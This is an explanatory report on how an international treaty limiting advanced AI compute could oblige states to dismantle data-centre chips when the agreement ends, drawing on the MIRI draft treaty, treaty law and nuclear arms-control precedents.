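# Dismantling dangerous AI capabilities when an international agreement ends: legal duties, technical methods, verification and enforcement

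## What an AI agreement would limit and how it could end

An international agreement to limit advanced AI would be a treaty in which states promise not to build AI systems above a certain power and let other states check that they keep the promise. Such a treaty could leave in place data centres full of specialised chips, and the AI models that companies had trained on them before the limits took effect. Dismantlement means putting that hardware or those models beyond use, by destroying or disabling them, taking the hardware out of the country or deleting the model files. No such treaty appears to be in force, so there is no AI precedent for whether a treaty can oblige a state to do this when the treaty ends or the state leaves it. Any answer therefore draws on older arms treaties, technical work on verification and draft agreements.

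*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation. Scher and colleagues want to postpone artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades, because they doubt that anyone will know how to control it by the time companies can build it. They acknowledge that experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but argue that even a one-in-ten chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The draft is still useful to readers who find that premise too strong, because a government that wanted limits for fear of war, misuse or mass unemployment would also have to decide what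 to do with the chips.

### What advanced AI is made from

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that together determine how the model behaves. Developers run training code that feeds the model enormous quantities of data and adjusts the weights automatically. Training takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Thousands of AI chips do the arithmetic, wired together in a data centre with its own power supply and cooling. Running the finished model for users, known as inference, also takes chips. AI development depends on skilled researchers too, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people can push the research forward.

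Chips are the easiest of these ingredients to limit because they are physical objects that are expensive and hard to make. Model weights can be copied like any other file, and no government can recall them once a developer has released them openly. Algorithms are in published papers and researchers' memories. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a frontier project needs thousands of such chips. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, where the leading manufacturer, TSMC, has its factories. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and land. Inspectors can count chips, monitor how their owners use them and confirm that they are switched off.

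The number of chips is still only a proxy for what people can do with them, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as hardware, though its authors call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea.

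### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft measures clusters of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100. A set of chips above the limit of 16 is a "covered chip cluster". The main thresholds are these:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
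| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Holding AI chips together or networked | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities open to inspection |

The limits on training and on chips work together. The paper estimates that sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need 7.3 days to reach the lower training threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper one of 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold in secret, but would struggle to reach the upper one. The chip limit would barely affect hobbyists, since few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

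The ban would immediately restrict the companies that build the leading models, holding training well below current practice. Scher and colleagues put two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, at about 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. These were near-frontier models in 2025, and each took three to five times what the draft would allow. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. Developers publish little about the computing behind their largest models, so the gap for those is harder to state, but it can be roughly gauged from the hardware. On the same assumptions as before, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would exceed the limit in under three hours, and in a hundred days it could perform more than 800 times the permitted amount.

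The thresholds would have to be lowered as training became more efficient. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency continued, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the level at which the draft requires a report. The draft gives the job of updating the thresholds to a Coalition Technical Body, an international staff under a Director-General, which would also track chips, review training runs and keep a list of approved training methods. The Director-General could change the thresholds immediately, for thirty days, if delay would be a security risk.

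An Executive Council would sit above this technical body, initially with two members, the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could begin only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved it in writing. Parties would have 120 days after entry into force to move their covered clusters into declared facilities and register them, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days.

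The MIRI draft lets companies keep their chips and go on running the models they already have, however large the original training run was. An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is stricter. It also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting from 10^21, but it bars states from allowing the possession and use of systems above the limit as well as their development. A state would therefore have to give up its largest models when it joined Miotti's treaty, while the MIRI draft leaves the question of giving them up until the agreement ends.

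### Four ways an agreement can end

The drafters hope the agreement will end in success. Scher and colleagues suggest that alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) might by then have years of solved problems behind it, with a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. There might also be strong controls on misuse and a single cautious development project under global monitoring. Such conditions are relaxation conditions if meeting them loosens the limits, and termination conditions if meeting them ends the agreement. The MIRI draft leaves the decision to the Executive Council, where either the United States or China could block it. Miotti would leave it to an international agency, which could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. After such a success, the parties would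 have little reason to destroy anything, because the limits would be loosened only once the hardware was safe to use.

Under a fixed term, by contrast, every party is released on the same day, a date they have all known for years, whether or not anybody has solved the safety problem. Each state then has reason to prepare for expiry and to suspect the others of preparing too. The MIRI draft avoids this by having no end date. It accepts that a shorter pause, of five years for example, might reduce the risk substantially, but objects that it might also prove too short. Governments may well still prefer a fixed term, because it is easier to promise restraint for a few years than indefinitely.

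Withdrawal frees one state while the others stay bound. Arms control treaties commonly permit it. The MIRI draft does too, on twelve months' notice, during which the leaving state must hand over or disable its covered clusters. The damage depends on which state leaves. A small country that quit would face a coalition that still included the United States and China. If either of those two quit, the Executive Council in its original form would lose half its members and the agreement would lose most of its purpose, even if the remaining parties were still legally bound.

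Agreements also collapse when one side breaches them or is believed to have done so. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either. Scher and colleagues foresee similar pressure on an AI agreement. Leaders who suspected a secret project abroad would have to weigh the danger of letting it continue against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Inspectors can do little in such a collapse, because the parties that would have to let them in no longer trust each other, and none may be willing to disarm first.

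### Why hardware matters on the way out

The case for dismantlement starts with the equipment that an agreement leaves in place. While the agreement is in force, inspectors monitor the chips and can raise the alarm if a state starts a banned training run. When it ends, inspections stop, but the state still has working chips already gathered in large facilities, along with its old models, training code and engineers. It could start a banned run almost at once. A state's breakout time is the time it would need to build a prohibited system after deciding to do so, and intact data centres make it short.

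Scher and colleagues raise this objection against their own plan. They write that if the parties decommissioned existing chips and the factories that supply them, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others ample time to intervene. They chose the more permissive design because they thought it was politically easier and because it preserves the benefits of existing AI. They rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the rules to offset the added risk. That risk is reasonable while verification lasts, but verification lapses at exit. A duty to dismantle at that point is meant to restore the safety margin that the parties gave up at the beginning.

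A state that leaves with its data centres intact also gives its rivals a reason to leave, since it could train larger models while those that stayed could not. The paper cites the risk that one withdrawal to race for superintelligence might set off others as a reason to make withdrawal harder. But the same chips run ordinary services that the agreement permits, so a state told to surrender them loses much more than the ability to break the rules, and a state that foresees this may decline to join.

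### Where politics stands in late 2026

There appears to be no binding international limit on the size of training runs or on the AI chips a state may hold. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement was missing, and governments have since done far less than it would require.

In the United States, the main new instrument is a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters, the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards of internal control in place, and an independent committee of each board is to have met to review compliance. These commitments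 cover how companies supervise their models, but do not cap training runs or bind any state.

In September 2026 the White House announced that the US and China would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the talks, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

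Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* recorded no major breakthrough. Even if both sides keep their word, the understanding would not limit how large a model anyone may train, because it concerns how armed forces use AI.

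This is early progress under the staged plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft. Joint declarations by heads of state come in the first stage and secure communication channels in the second. Negotiations on a training ban and on moving chips into monitored facilities begin only in the third.

The existing hard limits on hardware between the two countries are American export controls, which the United States imposes on China and can change alone. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them by extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. Export controls slow a rival's purchases, but they give neither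 side the right to inspect the other's data centres or require their closure.

Some people in the industry and in Congress are calling for something stronger. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and urged researchers to leave their "default path". VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, provided they do not "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in *Bessent*, Frudd 2026). A duty to dismantle data centres would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

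## Writing a duty that still binds when the agreement ends

States can keep a duty to dismantle AI hardware binding after the agreement ends, but they have to write this into the text, because by default the parties to a treaty no longer have to perform it once it ends. They also have to choose the duty's legal form carefully, because a clause that works when one state leaves with proper notice may have no effect when the whole agreement expires.

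The default rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how states make, interpret and end treaties. China joined it in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, so it does not bind the United States as a treaty. The State Department nevertheless regards many of its provisions, though not necessarily all, as customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe they must. The most important rule here is that a treaty may provide for duties after its own end, and American practice is consistent with it. The 2012 US model investment treaty, for example, keeps its protections in force for ten years after termination. An AI agreement would still do better to repeat the rules it needs than to rely on custom.

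### When a state may leave

Under Article 54 of the Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice.

Drafters might therefore try to prevent withdrawal by leaving it out of the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) rates this option low on precedent and on respect for sovereignty. Silence also lets states argue that they have a right to withdraw anyway. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), the expert text from which states negotiated the Convention, describes a conference on the law of the sea where delegates voted 32 to 12 against adding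 an exit clause. Some of them thought customary law already gave states a right to leave. A state that won that argument about an AI agreement would leave with its data centres intact, because the agreement would set no conditions on withdrawal.

Article 44 also normally requires a withdrawing state to leave the whole treaty, so the state could not drop the dismantlement clause and keep the rest. Leaving would release it from the clause too, unless the drafters had made the clause survive withdrawal.

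A serious breach by one party gives the others another way out. The victim of a breach can usually suspend a multilateral treaty only in its dealings with the offender. This does not work for disarmament, because a state cannot rearm against one party and stay disarmed towards the others. With disarmament in mind, the International Law Commission provided in Article 60 that any innocent party may suspend the entire treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. A serious breach of an AI agreement would almost certainly meet this test. If the United States found a secret Chinese training run, it could suspend its own obligations, including any to destroy chips, without asking anyone. It could not end a multilateral treaty alone, but it could end a bilateral treaty with China.

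Suspension is the milder outcome, because Article 72 forbids acts that would obstruct the treaty from resuming, and a race to build superintelligence would be hard to reconcile with that. Any rules on breach in the treaty itself also override Article 60. Negotiators could therefore agree that one state's cheating never suspends the duty to dismantle, but this would require the wronged state to disarm before the state that cheated.

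Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, the change radically transforms what they still have to do, and they did not foresee it. Finke thinks the most likely case is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Members would find it difficult to call that danger unforeseen, because it has already been discussed in print. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this ground to abandon a dam treaty with Czechoslovakia, and held that advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. A government that cited unexpectedly fast AI progress could expect a similar ruling.

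States have often used such grounds as pretexts. *Second report on the law of treaties* (Waldock, 1963), written for the Commission, therefore put the burden of proof on the state that claims to be free of a treaty. Under Article 65, that state must give its reasons and normally wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can start conciliation, which ends in non-binding recommendations. China rejected the article on conciliation when it joined the Convention, and the United States is not a party, so neither has accepted this conciliation procedure.

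If an exit duty applies only to a state that gives ordinary notice of withdrawal, a state can avoid it by alleging a breach and leaving through the three-month route. The clause should cover departure on any ground.

### What Article 70 releases

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the end of a treaty releases the parties from "any obligation further to perform the treaty", but does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that they created by carrying it out before it ended. The same rules apply to a single state that withdraws, from the day its withdrawal takes effect. Both rules are defaults, which the parties can replace in the treaty or by later agreement.

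An unfinished dismantlement does not fit clearly into either category. Suppose a state withdraws under the MIRI draft, and a third of its chips still work on the last day of its notice period. The other parties would argue that the obligation to dismantle arose when the state gave notice and therefore survives. The departing state would reply that scrapping the remaining chips is further performance, which it no longer owes. The International Law Commission knew that lawyers disagreed about the legal basis of rights that outlive a treaty, but saw no need to settle the disagreement.

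An arbitration between France and New Zealand suggests how a tribunal might decide. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in 1985. France later agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but took both home early. In 1990 the tribunal found that France had broken the agreement, but did not order it to send them back because the three years had run out. On that reasoning, a state that stalled until its notice expired would be liable for the breach but might still keep the chips.

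The MIRI draft is open to this kind of stalling. It obliges the departing state to help others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous systems, but the withdrawal can take effect without that certification. A government could also stall for eleven months, revoke its notice, as Article 68 of the Convention allows, and give notice again later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit measures go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text in the same project, warns that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

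Drafters could fix the clause by making withdrawal take effect only after inspectors have certified that the dismantling is complete. Until then, the state would remain bound by the whole treaty, including its inspections. But whoever issues the certificate could keep a state in the treaty indefinitely, and the United States and China would each be very unlikely to accept the other having that power. Letting the state leave on time is probably easier, if the treaty provides that the duty to dismantle continues until the work is complete and that a neutral arbitrator settles disputes about whether it is.

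Without such a clause, general international law would do little to bind states once the agreement ends. Article 43 preserves duties that a state has apart from the treaty it is leaving. For example, a state that leaves a treaty on the conduct of war must still obey the customary laws of war. No comparable custom limits training runs or chip stocks. An AI agreement might create one if enough states followed it for long enough, but the departure of a leading AI power would be evidence against such a custom.

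States that never joined are even harder to bind. Under Articles 34 and 35, a treaty creates obligations for an outsider only if it expressly accepts them in writing, whereas a state that has withdrawn agreed to the surviving duty while it was a party. Taiwan, the source of most AI chips, would probably be outside the agreement from the start. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, a three-way deal with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency under which Taiwan accepts international inspections. Any exit duty would have to be written into the equivalent AI deal too.

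### Treaties whose duties outlast them

Survival clauses are well established, and the International Law Commission gave two examples in 1966. A convention on nuclear-powered ships keeps operators liable for accidents for a period after it ends, if they obtained their licences while it was in force. The European Convention on Human Rights keeps a departing state answerable for what it did as a member. The Commission considered that such conditions clearly prevail over the default rule.

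Investment treaties have tested the idea more often. Their survival clauses commonly protect existing foreign investments for ten to twenty years after a state leaves. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016, but the treaty protects existing investments for twenty years after withdrawal. Rockhopper, a British oil company, could therefore still bring a claim in 2017 over a refused offshore licence. Arbitrators awarded it €190 million in 2022, but a review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the survival clause.

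Investors pursue these claims because they have money at stake and a tribunal to go to. Nobody has an equivalent private interest in seeing another country's chips destroyed, so governments would have to bring the case themselves. When an investor wins, the arbitrator can order a payment, and courts in other countries can collect it from the state's assets there. But only the state itself, or someone using force, can disable chips inside its borders.

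A surviving duty may achieve little against a determined government, as Russia has shown. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and the court in Strasbourg has continued to judge its conduct up to that date. But Russia had already passed a law under which it would not carry out the court's new judgments.

An AI survival clause would therefore have to preserve the inspectors' right of entry as well as the duty to dismantle. If that right lapsed on the day a state left, nobody could check the remaining work. The clause would also have to preserve the procedure for settling disputes and any promise of payment to the departing state.

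The parties can also abolish a survival clause by agreement. In 2020, 23 European Union countries agreed to end their investment treaties with one another and cancelled the survival clauses at the same time. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could remove the duty for everyone by themselves, because amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees. These two states also have the most hardware to lose. Requiring all parties to approve any change to the exit clause would prevent them from removing the duty alone.

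### Four legal forms compared

Negotiators could use a notice-period duty, a survival clause, a separate contract or a resolution of the UN Security Council, alone or in combination. They perform differently in the three situations that matter:

| Legal form | The agreement expires | A state withdraws lawfully | A state openly repudiates the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty performed during the notice period | Does nothing, because nobody gives notice | Works if the state finishes on time | Binds in law once triggered, but the state can ignore it |
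| Survival clause | Binds all parties if it covers expiry | Binds the state until it finishes | Binds in law, but the state can ignore it |
| Supply or custody contract | Continues on its own terms | Continues on its own terms | Protects hardware held abroad; the state can seize hardware at home |
| Security Council resolution | Continues until its end date or repeal | Binds every UN member it addresses | Binds in law, but the US or China can veto a new resolution |

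The notice-period duty is useful because it applies while the state is still a party, has inspectors in the country and has a reason to keep good relations. But it works badly when an agreement expires. The MIRI clause, for instance, covers only a state that withdraws, so if all the parties ended the agreement together, none would have to dismantle anything. An agreement with a fixed term would need a separate deadline before its last day and a survival clause for any unfinished dismantling.

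A contract avoids Article 70 because it is separate from the treaty. The International Law Commission distinguished treaties from agreements that states make under a country's national law, and a chip lease under English law would be one of the latter. The supplier would own the chips throughout the lease and could demand them back if the customer's government left the AI agreement, much as some nuclear suppliers reserve a right of return. If governments made the custody arrangement a separate treaty instead, they would have to restrict withdrawal from it too, or a state could leave both treaties on the same day.

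Contracts are best suited to countries that import their chips. They would do much less to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, or China if it relied on domestic ones. A lease also offers little protection if the customer's government decides to seize the equipment. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger arrangement, in which states place important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew from the agreement. The infrastructure's location would then matter more than the legal promise, but the great powers would have to trust the host countries with assets that their economies might depend on.

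A Security Council resolution can bind every member of the United Nations, including states that never joined the AI agreement, and the UN Charter gives it priority over their other treaties. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and either would veto an order to scrap its own data centres once it had decided to leave the agreement.

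The Council could avoid a later veto by the departing power if it adopted a resolution when the agreement began, with a duty that took effect automatically on departure. Cancelling the duty would then require a new resolution, which the other veto powers could block. The Council used a related design for Iran in 2015, under which old sanctions would return unless it voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise it. An automatic duty can still fail if powerful states dispute whether it was validly triggered.

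None of these forms can physically stop a state that repudiates the agreement and keeps its hardware at home, but an unlawful repudiation does not release that state from its duties. A repudiation that the Convention does not permit is a serious breach, and the Commission agreed that even a serious breach does not automatically end a treaty. The other parties should therefore suspend their own obligations rather than terminate the treaty with the offender, since termination would release it from further performance. Finke assumes that the members of an AI agreement would have no technical means of halting one another's development, and concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a clear legal duty is useful because it makes the breach hard to deny. Whether the breach could also justify force depends on the law on self-defence.

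### Compelling private owners

The treaty would bind governments, but companies own most of the chips. A government that had to dismantle the companies' clusters would need power over those companies under its own law. In the United States, that power would generally have to come from a statute, because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that many treaty commitments are not enforceable in American courts until Congress legislates.

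The law that Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model. Under the law, anyone who makes, owns or uses a chemical weapon commits a crime, and courts can order offenders to forfeit the weapon. If a company refuses to admit international inspectors, officials must get a warrant from a judge. Owners can sue the government for compensation if the actions of officials or inspectors amount to a taking of their property.

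An equivalent AI statute could make it illegal to keep a covered cluster after a set date, give officials power to enter and disable it, and require operators to hand over their inventories. It would have to define precisely what it covers. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused to apply the chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals to injure her husband's lover, because Congress had not clearly meant it to cover such a local crime.

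The comparison fails on cost. The American government owned the chemical weapons it finished destroying in 2023, so the main burden on private industry was inspection. An AI agreement would require companies to give up some of their most valuable equipment. The chips in one data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, excluding the buildings and power supply, though older chips would be worth less.

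The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If officials moved chips into foreign custody, the owners would have a strong claim to compensation. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The claim would be less certain if officials ordered owners to disable chips on their own premises. Owners of bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, received no compensation after a 2018 rule required them to destroy or surrender the devices. A federal appeals court reasoned that machine guns were already banned when the owners bought their bump stocks, so they had never had a secure right to keep anything that officials might validly classify as a machine gun.

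By that reasoning, Congress could reduce the compensation owed by passing the dismantlement law when the agreement began. Companies that bought chips afterwards would know that their ownership was conditional. The government would have a weaker case against paying for chips bought before then. It could buy some of those early, as Scher and colleagues suggest in their plan for gathering chips into monitored facilities. They also suggest subsidising electricity for owners who move their chips, and paying a reduced price for broken chips so that officials can certify their destruction. The government would not have to seize any chips it already owned when the agreement ended.

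Foreign owners could also seek compensation under investment treaties that forbid expropriation without payment. Those treaties have survival clauses, so a government could not quickly escape the claims by cancelling the treaties. The International Law Commission explained that Article 70 protects the rights of states and has nothing to do with the "vested interests" of individuals, so the article itself does not help these owners. The AI agreement should therefore settle who pays, and how much, before companies and governments go to arbitration over it.

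The parties should also insist that each other's statutes be in place before the treaty takes effect, because a government that has decided to leave the agreement has little reason to ask its legislature for power to destroy its own country's data centres. Congress could still repeal the American statute later. Repeal would not excuse the United States under international law, because a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, but it would leave American officials with no authority to enter a data centre and switch off the chips.

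## What nuclear and arms control treaties require of a state that leaves

None of the main nuclear and arms control treaties requires a state to disarm because it is leaving. They require notice and usually an explanation, and after that the state may keep whatever it has built. Since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003 with its reactor intact, governments have repeatedly proposed that a departing state should give up its nuclear supplies, but have never agreed on a binding rule.

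### The usual exit clause

The NPT of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Every other member must forgo them and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice describing those events. Finke mistakenly gives the notice period as six months.

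The phrase "extraordinary events" comes from talks in Moscow in 1963 on a treaty to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the NPT for the American and Soviet sides, trace its history in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The British and American draft listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a nuclear test by a country outside the treaty. Everyone understood this to mean China. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted no hint of China in the text, so the two sides settled on the vaguer phrase.

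When American and Soviet negotiators reused the clause for the NPT, they added requirements to notify the Security Council and to state the reasons for leaving. Brazil complained that this restricted the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed, but defended the change on the grounds that the Council is responsible for international peace. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, conclude that if a withdrawal threatens the peace, the Council may delay it, forbid it or attach conditions.

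That reading is plausible, but Article X itself adds little. The leaving state "decides" for itself whether its interests are in jeopardy, and in 2005 the United States called withdrawal a "sovereign right". The Security Council's power to act against threats to peace comes from the UN Charter and would exist without Article X. The article does give other governments a warning, time to respond and a set of stated reasons that they can dispute.

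The MIRI draft copies the "extraordinary events" wording but leaves out both of the NPT's additions. A departing state would have to notify only the Coalition Technical Body, not the Security Council, and would not have to give reasons. The drafters could easily add both requirements.

### How states have used it

The notice periods in the main treaties range from three months to two years:

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
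|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | North Korea gave notice in 1993 and revived it in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | No withdrawals |
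| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Six months | The United States left in August 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | No withdrawals |
| New START (2010) | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months, or longer during a war | No withdrawals |

Japan used its notice period to prepare. The Washington treaty capped battleships at 35,000 tons, and Japanese naval staff began designing the Yamato, a ship of more than 60,000 tons, the year Japan gave notice. The shipyard laid the ship's keel in November 1937, less than a year after the limits ended. The other naval powers had two years' warning, but the treaty gave them no right to stop the design work.

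The United States moved even faster after leaving the ABM Treaty, which had restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile states. Crews broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska two days after the withdrawal took effect. By then, Russia had responded by abandoning START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had not yet come into force. Scher and colleagues fear a similar chain reaction if a state withdraws from an AI agreement.

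The INF Treaty required nothing of a state that left, but the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, so the United States had no banned missiles to put back into service when it withdrew in 2019. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile by adapting naval technology that the treaty had never covered. Fielding a working system took much longer, and the US Army first sent one abroad in 2024. Destroying weapons at the start of the agreement therefore gave the other side years before the United States fielded new ones.

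New START is the best example of a treaty that expired. It limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia for ten years, and the parties extended it once for another five. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired, there had been no inspections for almost six years. A fixed-term AI agreement could lose its inspectors in the same way, and then no one would be on site to check any dismantling of hardware planned for its final months.

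The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has the most restrictive exit in the table. A state that is fighting a war when its twelve-month notice period ends stays bound until the war ends. The clause is a precedent for delaying a withdrawal until some condition is met, though it does not require the state to disarm. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the members that accepted this delay had no nuclear weapons to give up.

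### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium, a material for nuclear bombs, than it had declared. They asked to see other sites near its reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korea refused. After the IAEA's board backed the inspectors, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and accusing the inspectors of bias. Bunn and Timerbaev consider both reasons inadequate, because such exercises were routine and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991.

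The Security Council had the full three months to respond. Four of its five permanent members appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China would not agree. The Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, and North Korea ignored the request. After direct talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

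A second crisis followed in 1994, and former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang to calm it. (Both of Bunn's articles wrongly place this visit before the 1993 suspension.) The Agreed Framework of that October froze the plutonium programme for most of a decade. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and stopped delivering oil under the deal.

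On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that 89 days of its three-month notice period had already passed in 1993, so only one remained. Nothing in Article X allows a state to suspend its notice and resume it ten years later, but this objection mattered little in practice once another three months had passed. North Korea also expelled the inspectors and declared itself "totally free" of its safeguards agreement. A standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so a valid exit also ends the inspections.

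China again opposed action by the Council and pressed for negotiations. Ford writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that China's resistance kept the Council from acting until North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. More notice would probably have made little difference, since the Council had done almost nothing with the three months' notice it had in 1993.

Five days after the test, the Council adopted resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea return to the NPT, ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, and imposed sanctions. The resolution legally bound a state that had left a treaty to dismantle what the treaty had prohibited. But it came 45 months after the exit, and North Korea did not obey the order. By the end of 2017 it had tested five more devices, despite increasingly severe sanctions. A comparable delay would be worse with AI, because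 a large training run takes only months.

NPT members have never settled whether North Korea left the treaty. If its withdrawal was invalid, the whole treaty still binds it. At members' conferences, officials have kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would imply that the country was still a member and throwing it away would imply that it was not. In 2026 members could not even agree to mention the problem, and the final draft at that year's review conference no longer referred to North Korea's nuclear programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

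### Proposals to recover or dismantle nuclear supplies

North Korea's exit led other governments to ask what a departing state should have to give up. In 2004 France proposed that a departing state should return any nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired from other countries as a member. Germany proposed that such items should stay under safeguards and be limited to peaceful use forever, and that a state already in breach should not be allowed to withdraw.

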